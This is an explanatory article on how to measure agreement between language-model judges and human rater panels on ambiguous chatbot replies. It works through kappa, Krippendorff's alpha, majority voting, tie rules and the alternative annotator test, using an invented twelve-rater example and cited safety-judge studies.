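# Agreement between language-model judges and human majority votes on ambiguous chatbot replies, and how to measure it

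## What is compared when a judge is checked against a small panel

A language-model judge is a language model, or a classifier built on one, that reads a chatbot's reply and labels it, for example as acceptable or unacceptable. Developers and researchers use judges because chatbots produce far more replies than people can read. Before relying on a judge, they usually compare its labels with those that a panel of human raters gave the same replies. This comparison is easy when the raters agree. It is harder when a reply is ambiguous, meaning that competent raters using the same instructions label it differently, because there is no single human answer for the judge to match.

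### The judge and its human check

A judge is given a set of written criteria and a reply, usually with the user's message, and returns a label or a score. The criteria are often the same ones the human raters had. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 language models on 20 collections of human-rated text. They used the raters' original instructions as the prompt wherever they had them, and added an instruction to answer with one of the permitted labels and not to explain. *Tiny Moves* (2026) instead gave two human raters the exact prompt that the model had received. If the raters and the judge work from different rules, a gap between their labels may come from the rules rather than the judge.

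Judges are checked against people because the quality of a reply, unlike the answer to a sum, cannot be checked any other way. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) write in *ALTRA-TEST* that human judgment defines the correct label. Good performance on one task also does not guarantee good performance on another. Bavaresco's team found that models matched people well on some tasks and worst on toxicity and safety. On conversations from DICES, a collection in which many people rate the safety of chatbot replies, GPT-4o agreed with the raters less often than chance would predict. That result is a poor guide to current judges, because the models dated from 2024 and the researchers partly blamed guardrails that made them refuse to give a label. More recent results are still uneven, however. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judge studies in medicine, reports that Claude Opus 4.6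 agreed well with people when it validated medical concepts (0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much less well after researchers altered the concepts (0.24).

A human check has its own weakness, which Bavaresco and colleagues concede: people and models may agree because they share a bias.

Many such checks start as pilots. In medicine and the social sciences, a pilot study is a small version of a later study, which researchers run to refine their procedures and instruments (Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos, 2026, *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"*). Ten to fifteen people is a familiar size for a pilot. *Sample size of 12 per group rule of thumb* (Julious, 2005) recommends twelve people per group for pilot clinical trials that have no earlier data to plan from, citing feasibility, regulation and precision about the mean and variance. Twelve is also customary in human–computer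 interaction. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) reviewed every paper at the field's main conference in 2014 and found that twelve was the most common number of participants, used in 57 studies, or about 10% of those that gave a number.

Neither precedent shows that twelve is enough for checking a judge. Julious was writing about clinical trials, where the aim is to estimate a mean and a variance, not about yes-or-no labels on chatbot replies. Caine warns against assuming a sample size is right just because many others have used it. Bell, Whitehead and Julious (2018) note in *Guidance for using pilot studies to inform the design of intervention trials* that estimates from pilots are poor because pilots are small.

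Studies use few raters and few replies mostly because of cost, which multiplies because every rater must label every extra reply. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students each scored 150 items on three different scales, which made 5,400 scores. Twelve items would have needed 432. Other studies limit either the number of raters or the number of items. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used three raters and began with a pilot of 18 submissions, one from each configuration of the study, to decide how large the full sample should be. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) had 19 undergraduates rate 16 items each.

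### Why competent people give different labels

In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that her 84-year-old father has had two near-misses at the wheel and refuses to stop driving. She asks how to disable his car without his noticing. The chatbot urges her to speak to his doctor first, then says that removing a certain fuse will keep the car from starting and that she could tell him the garage is waiting for a part. The raters' only criterion is that a reply is unacceptable if it helps the user to mistreat another person.

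Some raters will disagree because the instructions are unclear. The criterion leaves open whether a lie that protects someone counts as mistreatment, so two raters can both follow the instructions and reach different answers. Another sentence of guidance might resolve the disagreement.

If the developer writes that sentence, deceiving a competent adult counts as mistreatment unless it averts a serious danger. Two raters can interpret this the same way and still disagree because they hold different values. One cares a great deal about an old man's right to run his own life, and wants more than two near-misses before calling the danger serious. The other is more concerned about the pedestrians. Better wording will not resolve their disagreement unless the developer takes a side.

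Raters also disagree because some of them make mistakes. One rater might read the daughter's question, dislike the idea of sabotaging a car, and mark the reply unacceptable without weighing what the chatbot wrote. Another might press the wrong key. Such disagreement doesn't make the reply ambiguous, because the rater who made the mistake wasn't applying the instructions.

These sources of disagreement all occur in real safety data. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call them policy ambiguity, value pluralism and operational failure. They studied 350 DICES conversations, each labeled by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted the person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters repeatedly made the mistake of marking a reply unsafe whenever the user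 had behaved badly, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy had left unsettled.

Raters also differed by group. In one conversation a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this response unsafe, while older raters were more inclined to accept it. The researchers claim no causal link between a rater's group and a rater's values, and they inferred raters' reasons from the labels rather than asking for them. They also grant that unclear wording and differing values overlap, because clarifying a rule often means making a moral choice. Experts also disagreed when they rated the safety of mental-health chatbots, and *Expert Evaluation and the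 Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes their disagreement as "framework-based and normative".

Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Slips call for training and quality control, unclear rules need to be rewritten, and differing values require a decision about whose view should count. A developer can't tell from a vote count which remedy is needed, because a seven-to-five split looks the same whether the five misread the task or understood it and disagreed. For this reason, Oesterling and colleagues object to the usual practice of settling such cases by majority vote.

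### A constructed panel

A small example with **invented data** makes the arithmetic of agreement easier to follow. Twelve raters and a judge each label the same twelve replies. All twelve raters call the first reply unacceptable, eleven call the second unacceptable, and so on down to one for the twelfth, which is a more even spread than most real samples would have.

| Reply | Raters: unacceptable | Raters: acceptable | Majority label | Judge's label |
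|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | unacceptable | acceptable |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | none (tied) | unacceptable |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | acceptable | unacceptable |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | acceptable | acceptable |
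| 10 | 3 | 9 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 11 | 2 | 10 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | acceptable | acceptable |

The majority label is the one that more than half of the panel gave, which takes at least seven votes from twelve raters. Reply 7 has no majority label, and the raters were unanimous only on reply 1. The lone dissenters on replies 2 and 12 may have made a mistake or may have seen something the others missed.

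The table doesn't show who cast which vote, so very different panels could have produced its exact counts. The raters might differ sharply in strictness, their overall tendency to call replies unacceptable. In the extreme case, the strictest rater would object to all twelve replies, the next strictest to the first eleven, and so on down to a rater who objects only to reply 1. Or all twelve raters might be about equally strict, with six or seven objections each, but object to different things.

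The counts also don't settle what the judge's labels should be compared with. On reply 6, the judge's label of "acceptable" counts as one miss against the majority label, but as five matches and seven misses against the individual raters. Published checks use different comparisons, sometimes within a single study. *Tiny Moves* reports figures for the two raters against each other, for each rater against the judge, for all three together, and for the judge against a strict consensus that counts an error only if both people flagged it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* uses the average of three raters' scores. A statement that a judge "agrees with humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the judge was compared with individual raters or with a combined label or score, and how any combination was made.

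### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comparisons in which two labels are the same. It is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. If two raters ignore the replies and each pick "unacceptable" at random 90% of the time, they will both pick "unacceptable" 81% of the time and both pick "acceptable" 1% of the time, for a raw agreement of 82%.

Chance-corrected agreement takes out the part that such guessing would produce:

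chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the raw rate at which the raters' labels match. Expected agreement is the rate at which they would match if the raters kept their overall rates for each label but assigned the labels at random. The chance-corrected score is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

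In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six raters each labelled 30 chatbot replies, and the judge agreed with them in 86.7% of the 180 comparisons. The chance-corrected figure was 0.71. Together, these figures imply that about 54% agreement was expected by chance, and that the judge and the raters covered roughly seven tenths of the distance from there to 100%. Raw agreement makes the judge look better than the corrected figure does, yet studies report both kinds. The healthcare review plots raw agreement from 13 studies and chance-corrected agreement from 10. The correction can also produce very low values when nearly every reply carries the same label, even if the raters seldom differ.

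The three common coefficients all fit the formula above. They differ mainly in how they calculate expected agreement and in the kinds of data they can handle.

**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two parties who label the same replies, such as two raters, or a judge and one rater. It calculates chance agreement from how often each party uses each label. Suppose one rater calls 9 of 12 replies unacceptable, and another calls only 4 of those 9 unacceptable and the other 8 replies acceptable. They agree on 7 replies, or 58.3%. By chance, they would both choose "unacceptable" with probability 9/12 × 4/12 and both choose "acceptable" with probability 3/12 × 8/12, which adds up to 41.7%. Kappa is then (0.583 − 0.417) / (1 − 0.417), or 0.29.

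**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to more than two raters, provided that every reply has the same number of labels. It pools all the labels and calculates expected agreement from one overall rate. The same pair of raters gave 13 "unacceptable" labels out of 24, so pooling raises expected agreement to 50.3% and lowers the coefficient to 0.16. The coefficient falls because the raters differ in strictness, which Cohen's kappa accounts for when setting the chance level. If a judge is much stricter than the panel, the choice of coefficient can therefore change the conclusion about how well they agree.

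The general form of **Krippendorff's alpha**, given in Krippendorff's *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is the same formula rearranged. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha pools the labels, but it adjusts for a small sample. It can also be used when some raters skipped some replies, and it can count a near miss on a graded scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted coefficients of this type may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, but add that their values are even harder to interpret. Weighting doesn't apply when there are only two labels, because there are no near misses.

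For the constructed panel, Cohen's kappa can compare the judge with any one set of labels, while Fleiss' kappa or alpha can describe the twelve raters as a group. Neither group measure depends on who cast which vote, so each gives the same value whether the raters differ in strictness or only in what they object to.

### How far the twelve raters agree with one another

Twelve raters form 66 pairs. On reply 1, all 66 pairs agree. On reply 2, the eleven who object form 55 agreeing pairs, and the dissenter agrees with nobody. On reply 7, which is tied, each group of six forms 15 pairs, so 30 pairs agree. For the twelve replies in table order, the numbers of agreeing pairs are 66, 55, 46, 39, 34, 31, 30, 31, 34, 39, 46 and 55. They add up to 506 out of 792, a pairwise raw agreement of 63.9%.

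That figure makes the panel look more consistent than it is. Even on the tied reply, 45% of pairs agree, because with only two labels, people cannot all disagree with one another.

For Fleiss' kappa, the raters called 78 of the 144 labels unacceptable, or 54.2%, and the other 66 acceptable, or 45.8%. Two labels drawn at random at those rates match with probability 0.542² + 0.458², which is 0.503. Hence:

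Fleiss' kappa = (0.639 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = **0.27**

For alpha, the second label comes from the 143 that remain after the first has left the pool. The chance of a match becomes (78 × 77 + 66 × 65) / (144 × 143), which comes to exactly 0.5, and so:

Krippendorff's alpha = (0.639 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = **0.28**

The difference between 0.27 and 0.28 comes entirely from alpha's adjustment for sample size and would shrink with more labels. By either coefficient, the raters' agreement is a little over a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

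Papers often describe such numbers in words, usually on the Landis and Koch scale, which calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *EUDAIMONIA* calls its 0.71 substantial on this scale. The cutoffs are conventions, so passing 0.61 doesn't make a judge safe to use, and the scale ignores the consequences of a wrong label. An overall grade can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, reports substantial agreement of 0.74 between a human consensus and the majority vote of three judges. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether the chatbot embellishes, to 0.97, so the overall grade would not help a developer who cared most about embellishment.

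On this scale the constructed panel's agreement is "fair". Omar and colleagues recommend their test for replacing human raters only where agreement is at least fair, which they put at 0.2 or more, so the panel would qualify. A developer who required "moderate" agreement before trusting any panel would not accept it, even with the same raters and labels.

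## The view that the judge should match the majority

The simplest standard for a judge is the label that most of the panel chose. A developer who takes this view collects the raters' votes on each reply and counts how often the judge gives the majority label. The majority can sometimes be wrong, but it has to be a better guide than whichever single rater the developer might have asked instead.

The clearest reason to think a judge should match the majority is that individual raters make slips. Suppose eleven raters all read a reply the same way, but each independently presses the wrong key one time in ten. A judge that labels the reply correctly will still disagree with any one rater 10% of the time. The majority label would be wrong only if at least six of the eleven slipped on the same reply, which would happen about three times in 10,000.

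A majority vote also gives the developer a decision to act on. A chatbot either sends a reply or withholds it, and a safety filter trained on human labels usually needs one label per reply. The resulting score is easy to understand because it is the share of replies on which the judge matched the majority, such as nine out of eleven.

Another defence of majorities doesn't depend on the raters' accuracy. Voting theorists have shown that with two options, majority rule is the only procedure that gives every voter equal weight, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. This may be the better defence in a case like the daughter and her father's car, where raters can disagree over values. A developer who has to pick one label can at least say that no rater counted for more than another, though this doesn't show that seven raters were correct and the other five mistaken.

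### Condorcet's argument

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument that majorities tend to be correct. Suppose that one of two labels is right, that each rater picks it 60% of the time, and that the raters decide independently. With three raters, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any single rater. With 11 raters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 15, about 79%.

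The argument assumes that raters are independent and competent. Independence means that one rater's mistake on a reply doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. Competence means that each rater is right more than half the time. If raters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. For example, when each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of 3 is right 35% of the time, on a panel of 11 about 25%, and on a panel of 15 about 21%.

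Raters who share a habit may not make their errors independently. Oesterling and colleagues found raters who repeatedly marked a reply unsafe because the user had behaved badly. If every member of a panel had this habit, and the user's behaviour misled all of them on 40% of replies and none of them on the rest, each rater would be right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example. The majority would also be right 60% of the time, whether the panel had three members or fifteen, because they would all be wrong about the same replies.

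Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. The raters on the misled panel, for example, are competent on average across all the replies, but they tend to make mistakes on the same ones. On any single misleading reply, they might err independently, but then most of them are more likely to be wrong than right. This problem is likely with ambiguous replies, since whatever makes a reply hard for one rater often makes it hard for the others.

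Condorcet's argument also requires a right answer. Another piece by Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*, calls the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind all such results. A rater who misread the daughter's question has missed a correct answer, and more votes help to outweigh the mistake. If the criterion allows both labels, however, a larger panel has no correct answer to converge on. The argument is therefore strong when raters disagree because some slip or misread, but weak when they disagree because they hold different values.

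An even-numbered panel can produce ties. With twelve raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 66.5% of the time and wrong 15.8% of the time, and the remaining 17.7% of votes are tied. Breaking the ties with a coin toss raises accuracy to 75%, the same as with eleven raters, so the twelfth rater adds to the labelling cost without improving accuracy.

### The judge's score on the constructed panel, and what to do with the tie

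In the constructed panel, eleven of the twelve replies have a majority label, and the judge matches it on nine, a raw agreement of 82%. The two mismatches are reply 6, which the judge accepts although seven raters objected, and reply 8, which it rejects although seven raters accepted it. A developer may care much more about the first mismatch than the second, but both lower raw agreement by the same amount.

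For Cohen's kappa, the panel's majority calls six of the eleven replies unacceptable and five acceptable, and so does the judge. Expected agreement is therefore (6/11)² + (5/11)², or 50.4%, and:

Cohen's kappa = (0.818 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = **0.63**

Both figures leave out reply 7, on which the panel split six to six. One developer might count a tie as unacceptable because a reply that half the panel objects to shouldn't go out, while another might count it as acceptable because the objectors weren't a majority. The judge rated reply 7 unacceptable, so this choice affects the judge's score.

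| Treatment of reply 7 | Judge's matches | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9 of 11 | 82% | 0.63 |
| Counted as unacceptable | 10 of 12 | 83% | 0.66 |
| Counted as acceptable | 9 of 12 | 75% | 0.50 |

One tied reply changes raw agreement by eight percentage points and lowers kappa from "substantial" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. Three ties among twelve replies could change raw agreement by 25 points. A researcher who picks the rule for ties after seeing the judge's labels can pick the one that gives the judge a higher score, perhaps without meaning to. Researchers should therefore write down the rule before anyone looks at those labels, and report the number of ties next to the score.

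No rule for handling tied votes is neutral. Leaving ties out discards the replies that most divided the panel, which are often the ones the developer was worried about. Counting ties as unacceptable makes sense for a filter whose missed harms are worse than its false alarms, but it no longer treats both labels equally, which is what made majority rule seem fair. Tossing a coin treats the labels equally but makes the score partly random.

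Recruiting an odd number of raters avoids ties on two-label tasks, provided that everybody labels every reply. If the developer instead drops a rater afterwards, the choice of whom to drop acts as a hidden tie rule. When reply 7 is tied at six votes each, removing someone who objected to it makes it acceptable by six votes to five, while removing someone who accepted it makes it unacceptable by the same margin.

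### Safety judges against a majority or a consensus

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a large check of the kind this view recommends. Their benchmark tests whether models that accept text, images, audio and video can resist harmful requests. It presents each of 972 requests in 24 formats, which gives 23,328 test cases. Five language models judge each response and vote yes or no on whether the tested model understood the input, whether its response is harmful, and whether it refused.

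To check the judges, three trained annotators independently labelled 500 responses, drawn at random in proportion to the models and formats in the benchmark. The researchers compared the judges' majority with the annotators' majority.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model understand? | 94.2% | 0.86 |
| Is the response harmful? | 89.6% | 0.78 |
| Did the model refuse? | 92.8% | 0.83 |

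These are good scores from a reasonably large sample. Harmfulness, which calls for the most judgment, has the lowest score. When the judges called a response harmful, the majority of annotators agreed 87% of the time.

The researchers then looked at 39 disagreements about harmfulness. They attributed 61.5% to borderline severity and 25.6% to cultural context, and called only five (12.8%) genuine errors by the judges. This is encouraging, but the breakdown leaves out 13 cases, since 89.6% agreement on 500 responses implies 52 disagreements. Calling a case borderline rather than a judge's error also requires deciding how far to trust the human majority on it, although the majority was supposed to be the standard.

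Pan and colleagues also infer from the agreement among their annotators, a kappa of 0.84, that the task's ambiguity causes most of the remaining disagreements. That figure seems to suggest the opposite. Annotators who agree this well probably found most of the responses clear, so the check is good evidence about ordinary responses but much weaker evidence about ambiguous ones. The benchmark itself refers a case to a person when the judges split three to two, as they did on 11.6% of harmfulness votes.

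Some studies replace the vote with a discussion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, the researchers adapted 16 messages from published clinical descriptions of people with delusions or hallucinations and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people each made 448 judgments, checking all 64 replies against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two raters who disagree have no majority, so they discussed those cases until they agreed on a label.

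Before that discussion, the two raters had agreed at a kappa of 0.80. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 against the labels they settled on, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, averaged over 25 runs of each judge. The best judge therefore comes close to the agreement between the two people. But the 0.80 measures agreement between people working separately, whereas the judges were compared with labels that those people had already corrected together. A discussion can catch slips that a vote between two people can't, but it can also let the more persuasive rater win. The raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so their consensus isn't an expert one.

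The three models' majority vote, at 0.74, did slightly worse than Gemini alone. The researchers suspect that the two weaker judges lowered the score, which can happen even when Condorcet's assumptions hold. If one of three independent judges is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, which is better than either weaker judge but well below the best one. Similarly, if one member of a human panel is a psychiatrist and the others are students, equal votes may produce a worse label than the psychiatrist would have given.

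On single criteria, the individual judges' scores ranged from 0.34, for Kimi on its worst criterion, to a perfect 1.00, for Gemini on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The researchers call the missing referral the least ambiguous criterion. They think embellishing a delusion, the criterion on which the three judges' vote did worst, is harder to define in observable terms. They warn that the figures for single criteria could change with more samples, since each is based on only 64 replies.

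### When the standard is an average

On graded scales, researchers usually compare the judge with the panel's average instead of its majority. An average keeps more information than a majority label, but a judge's scores can correlate with the average and still be far from it.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, had 16 practising managers rate AI-written decisions for ten business scenarios. Each manager scored every decision from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how closely it followed the stated constraints, how much the manager agreed with it, how well it was justified, and how easy it was to act on. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the same decisions, which gave 40 scores to compare with the managers' averages. The ambiguity lay mainly in the business tasks, so the study isn't a direct test of ambiguous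 replies, but its panel is about the size of a typical pilot.

The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' averages. Spearman's correlation compares only how two parties rank the same items, so a consistently harsh judge can still have a high correlation. This judge was harsher than the managers, averaging 3.53 against their 4.58, and it came within one point of their average on only 57.5% of the 40 scores.

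The judge's and managers' scores differed most on whether decisions kept to their constraints. The judge averaged 3.20 and the managers 4.66, yet their rankings correlated at 0.898. If a developer labeled anything below 4 unacceptable, the managers' average would pass and the judge's would fail. A high rank correlation is useful for choosing the better of two chatbots, but it's a poor reason to let the judge decide which replies are good enough to send.

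The managers' scores were also close to the top of the scale, so they differed little from one decision to another. Ozturk Birim and colleagues say this is why the correlation for how easily someone could act on a decision, 0.530, wasn't statistically significant. It affects the 57.5% figure too, because a judge that gave every decision a 5 without reading it would have come within one point wherever the managers averaged 4 or more.

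Pairs of managers correlated with each other at only 0.158 on average, and the researchers conclude that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. The comparison favours the judge because an average of 16 people is much steadier than any one of them. A fairer test would compare each manager with the average of the other fifteen. If every pair of managers correlated at exactly 0.158, each manager's correlation with that average would be roughly 0.34. The judge would still be ahead, but by much less than in the published comparison.

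### GPT-4 and the DICES conversations

A large panel removes some of these difficulties, and 123 raters labelled the 350 DICES conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe the data in *DICES Dataset*. In each conversation, a person chatted with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, for no more than five turns, with instructions to steer it onto sensitive topics. The raters, a separate group, labelled the chatbot's last reply using 16 safety categories, and trust-and-safety experts added their own labels with reasons. Because every rater saw every conversation, researchers can compare raters without worrying that some had easier material.

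Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used these conversations to test five language models as judges. They counted a rater as calling a reply unsafe if the rater had marked it as harmful, biased, misleading, politically partisan or polarizing. They also removed 11 raters who had disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, several of whom had called nearly everything safe or nearly everything unsafe. The dataset's creators had excluded 19. Excluding some raters is sensible, but removing people for disagreeing with the majority also overstates how much the raters agreed.

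For each conversation, the researchers calculated the share of the remaining 112 raters who had called the reply unsafe. They then correlated the judge's labels with those shares, using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion. When GPT-4 was prompted to analyse the conversation before labelling the reply safe or unsafe, its correlation was 0.59. The median human rater's was 0.51, and GPT-4 did better than about four fifths of the individual raters.

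Individual raters were erratic, but the average of even three randomly chosen raters reflected the group's opinion much better than one rater did, correlating with the whole panel at 0.72. The average of more than a hundred was very stable. When the researchers split all the raters into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95. These results are good evidence for the idea behind majority voting.

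This stability also helped explain GPT-4's misses. GPT-4 labeled 27 conversations safe that most raters found unsafe, and 21 unsafe that most raters found safe. Ignoring ties, its raw agreement with the majority was about 86%. That sounds much better than a correlation of 0.59, but both figures describe the same labels. In 17 of the 27, the user had asked for medical, legal or other advice and received a harmless answer. Raters were more likely than GPT-4 to label a conversation unsafe because the chatbot gave advice at all. In 15 of the 21, the chatbot had used a stereotype that the raters didn't find harmful, such as a flattering one, or had answered a hateful remark neutrally.

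These patterns don't look like random errors by the judge or the raters. Movva and colleagues treat them as differences in values and suggest that a developer who wants the judge to be closer to the raters might get there by revising the prompt. Comparing the judge with the majority was enough to find this useful information. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and researchers have tried newer judges on the same conversations.

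### Whether a high score reflects only easy replies

The most serious objection to scoring a judge against the majority is that a high score may come almost entirely from replies nobody disagreed about. If nine in ten replies are plainly fine or plainly awful, a judge can get every contested reply wrong and still score 90%. This objection applies to the published checks in varying degrees. Pan and colleagues drew a representative sample, which is right for estimating how the judges perform on the benchmark but doesn't concentrate on hard cases, and the managers rated nearly everything highly.

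In the constructed panel example, suppose the developer added twenty replies that all twelve raters found unacceptable, and the judge labelled all twenty correctly. The judge's score would rise from 9 out of 11 to 29 out of 31, or 94%, but it would be no better at labelling the replies that had caused the trouble.

Defenders of the majority standard have a good answer, which is to report the score separately for each size of majority:

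| Raters in the majority | Replies | Judge's matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 or 9 | 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | 6, 8 | 0 of 2 |
| None (tied) | 7 | no majority to match |

The judge's 82% agreement comes from matching every majority of eight or more and no majority of seven. Adding unanimous replies would increase the count in the top row without changing the other rows. The developer can produce this breakdown from the votes already collected.

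This approach needs a panel large enough to have majorities of different sizes. Three annotators can only split three to nothing or two to one, and two raters who talk until they agree leave no margin to report unless someone also keeps their original labels. Twelve raters allow six sizes of majority, from seven to twelve, which gives a pilot-sized panel an advantage over the smaller ones many studies use.

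The bottom rows need cautious reading, however, because they cover only two replies, and a seven-to-five majority would become a tie if one rater changed sides. The judge's two misses may therefore be due as much to the panel as to the judge. The developer should still know about them. The overall score is a reasonable guide for choosing a judge to screen everyday conversations, if the sample has about the same mix of easy and hard replies as those conversations. But a developer who wants the judge to settle contested replies has to look at the narrow majorities, where this judge never matched the panel.

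## The view that the judge should be compared with a human rater

On this view, a judge's score against the majority means little until someone has scored a human rater in the same way to get a human baseline. A judge that matches the majority on 82% of replies is a poor substitute for a competent person who matches it on 95%, but if people match it on only 70%, the judge is already better than the extra rater the developer might have hired.

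Comparing the judge with a human rater suits the choice most developers face between using a judge and adding more raters. Raters who disagree with one another can't all match the same label, so a developer who requires near-perfect agreement holds the judge to a standard that human raters can't meet as a group.

### The human baseline on the constructed panel

The simplest way to compare the judge with a human rater is to pick a reply and a rater at random and check whether the judge and the rater gave the same label. In the constructed panel, they did in 104 of 144 cases, or 72.2%. Two randomly chosen raters agree 63.9% of the time, so the judge agrees with the raters more often than they agree with one another.

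No judge could reach 100%, because a single label cannot match every rater when the raters are split. The best strategy is to give the majority label on every reply, and either label on the tied one, which produces 108 matches out of 144, or 75%. The judge scored 72.2%, which is close to that maximum. It fell short only because it sided with five raters against seven on replies 6 and 8, losing two matches on each.

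A leave-one-out comparison keeps the majority as the standard. The developer removes one rater, finds the majority label among the other eleven, and checks whether the removed rater and the judge each match it. The developer repeats this for all twelve raters. On average, the judge matches the majority label 79.2% of the time, and the removed rater matches it 70.8% of the time.

Part of that lead comes from reply 7, where the raters tied. Removing any rater leaves a majority for the opposite side, so every rater disagrees with the majority of the others and scores zero on this reply, however carefully they read it. The judge matches that majority half the time. Without reply 7, the judge scores 81.8% and the average rater 77.3%, and the gap shrinks from 8.3 percentage points to 4.5.

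The comparison between random pairs is much less sensitive to the tie. Dropping reply 7 changes the judge's lead in that comparison from 8.3 to 8.7 points. A developer whose panel has an even number of raters should therefore report the leave-one-out figures with and without tied replies, or use the random-pair comparison instead.

### Why raters can't be scored against their own votes

Scoring each rater against the majority of the whole panel is easier, but it inflates the rater's score because that majority includes the rater's own vote. Suppose three raters ignore the replies and toss coins. Each will match the majority 75% of the time, because a rater is in the minority only when both of the others vote the opposite way. A judge that also tosses a coin will match the majority only 50% of the time, so the raters will seem far better than the judge even though all four are guessing.

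The advantage a rater gets from having their own vote counted in the majority shrinks as the panel grows, but it is still large at the size of a typical pilot. If eleven raters vote by coin toss, each matches the majority about 62% of the time. This advantage makes the human baseline too high, so a developer could reject a judge that is as good as the people it would replace.

### The alternative annotator test

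*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test needs at least three human raters and compares the judge with each in turn.

The developer first calculates an **alignment score** for each reply. This involves removing one rater, then finding what share of the others gave the judge's label and what share gave the removed rater's label. The judge accepted reply 6 of the constructed panel. If the removed rater objected, five of the other eleven agree with the judge and six agree with the removed rater, so the rater scores higher. For graded labels, the score can instead measure how far the judge's or rater's label is from the others' labels.

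The developer then uses these scores to calculate two **advantage probabilities**, one for the judge and one for the removed rater. Each is the share of replies on which that rater or judge has an alignment score at least as high as the other's. Ties count for both, so the two probabilities can add up to more than 100%. In the constructed panel, the judge's advantage probability averages 90.3% across the twelve raters, and the raters' averages 81.9%.

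Calderon and colleagues recommend the judge's average for comparing judges with one another, partly because it is easy to interpret. But the average can make a judge look better than it is. In 104 of the 144 comparisons behind the 90.3%, the judge and the rater gave the same label. A judge that called every reply unacceptable would still average 69%.

The third step is a **margin**, which makes this a non-inferiority test. Judges are cheaper than people, so a developer may accept one that is slightly worse. The test subtracts the margin from the rater's advantage probability and then checks whether the judge's is significantly higher than what remains:

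judge's advantage probability > rater's advantage probability − margin

Calderon and colleagues usually check significance with a paired t-test, which measures how consistently the difference appears across replies. They use a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Because experts cost more, a judge can trail a psychiatrist by more than it could trail a crowd worker and still pass. This is a sensible way to save money, but a developer who hired psychiatrists to catch dangerous replies may not want to allow the largest margin where expertise matters.

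The next step is to **correct for multiple tests**, because there are twelve tests, one per rater, and each gives the judge another chance to win by luck. The tests also overlap, since a rater left out of the panel for one test helps set the standard in the other eleven. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which tightens the threshold for significance so that, on average, at most 5% of the reported wins are false.

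The last step is to compute the **winning rate**, the share of raters the judge beats after this correction. A judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

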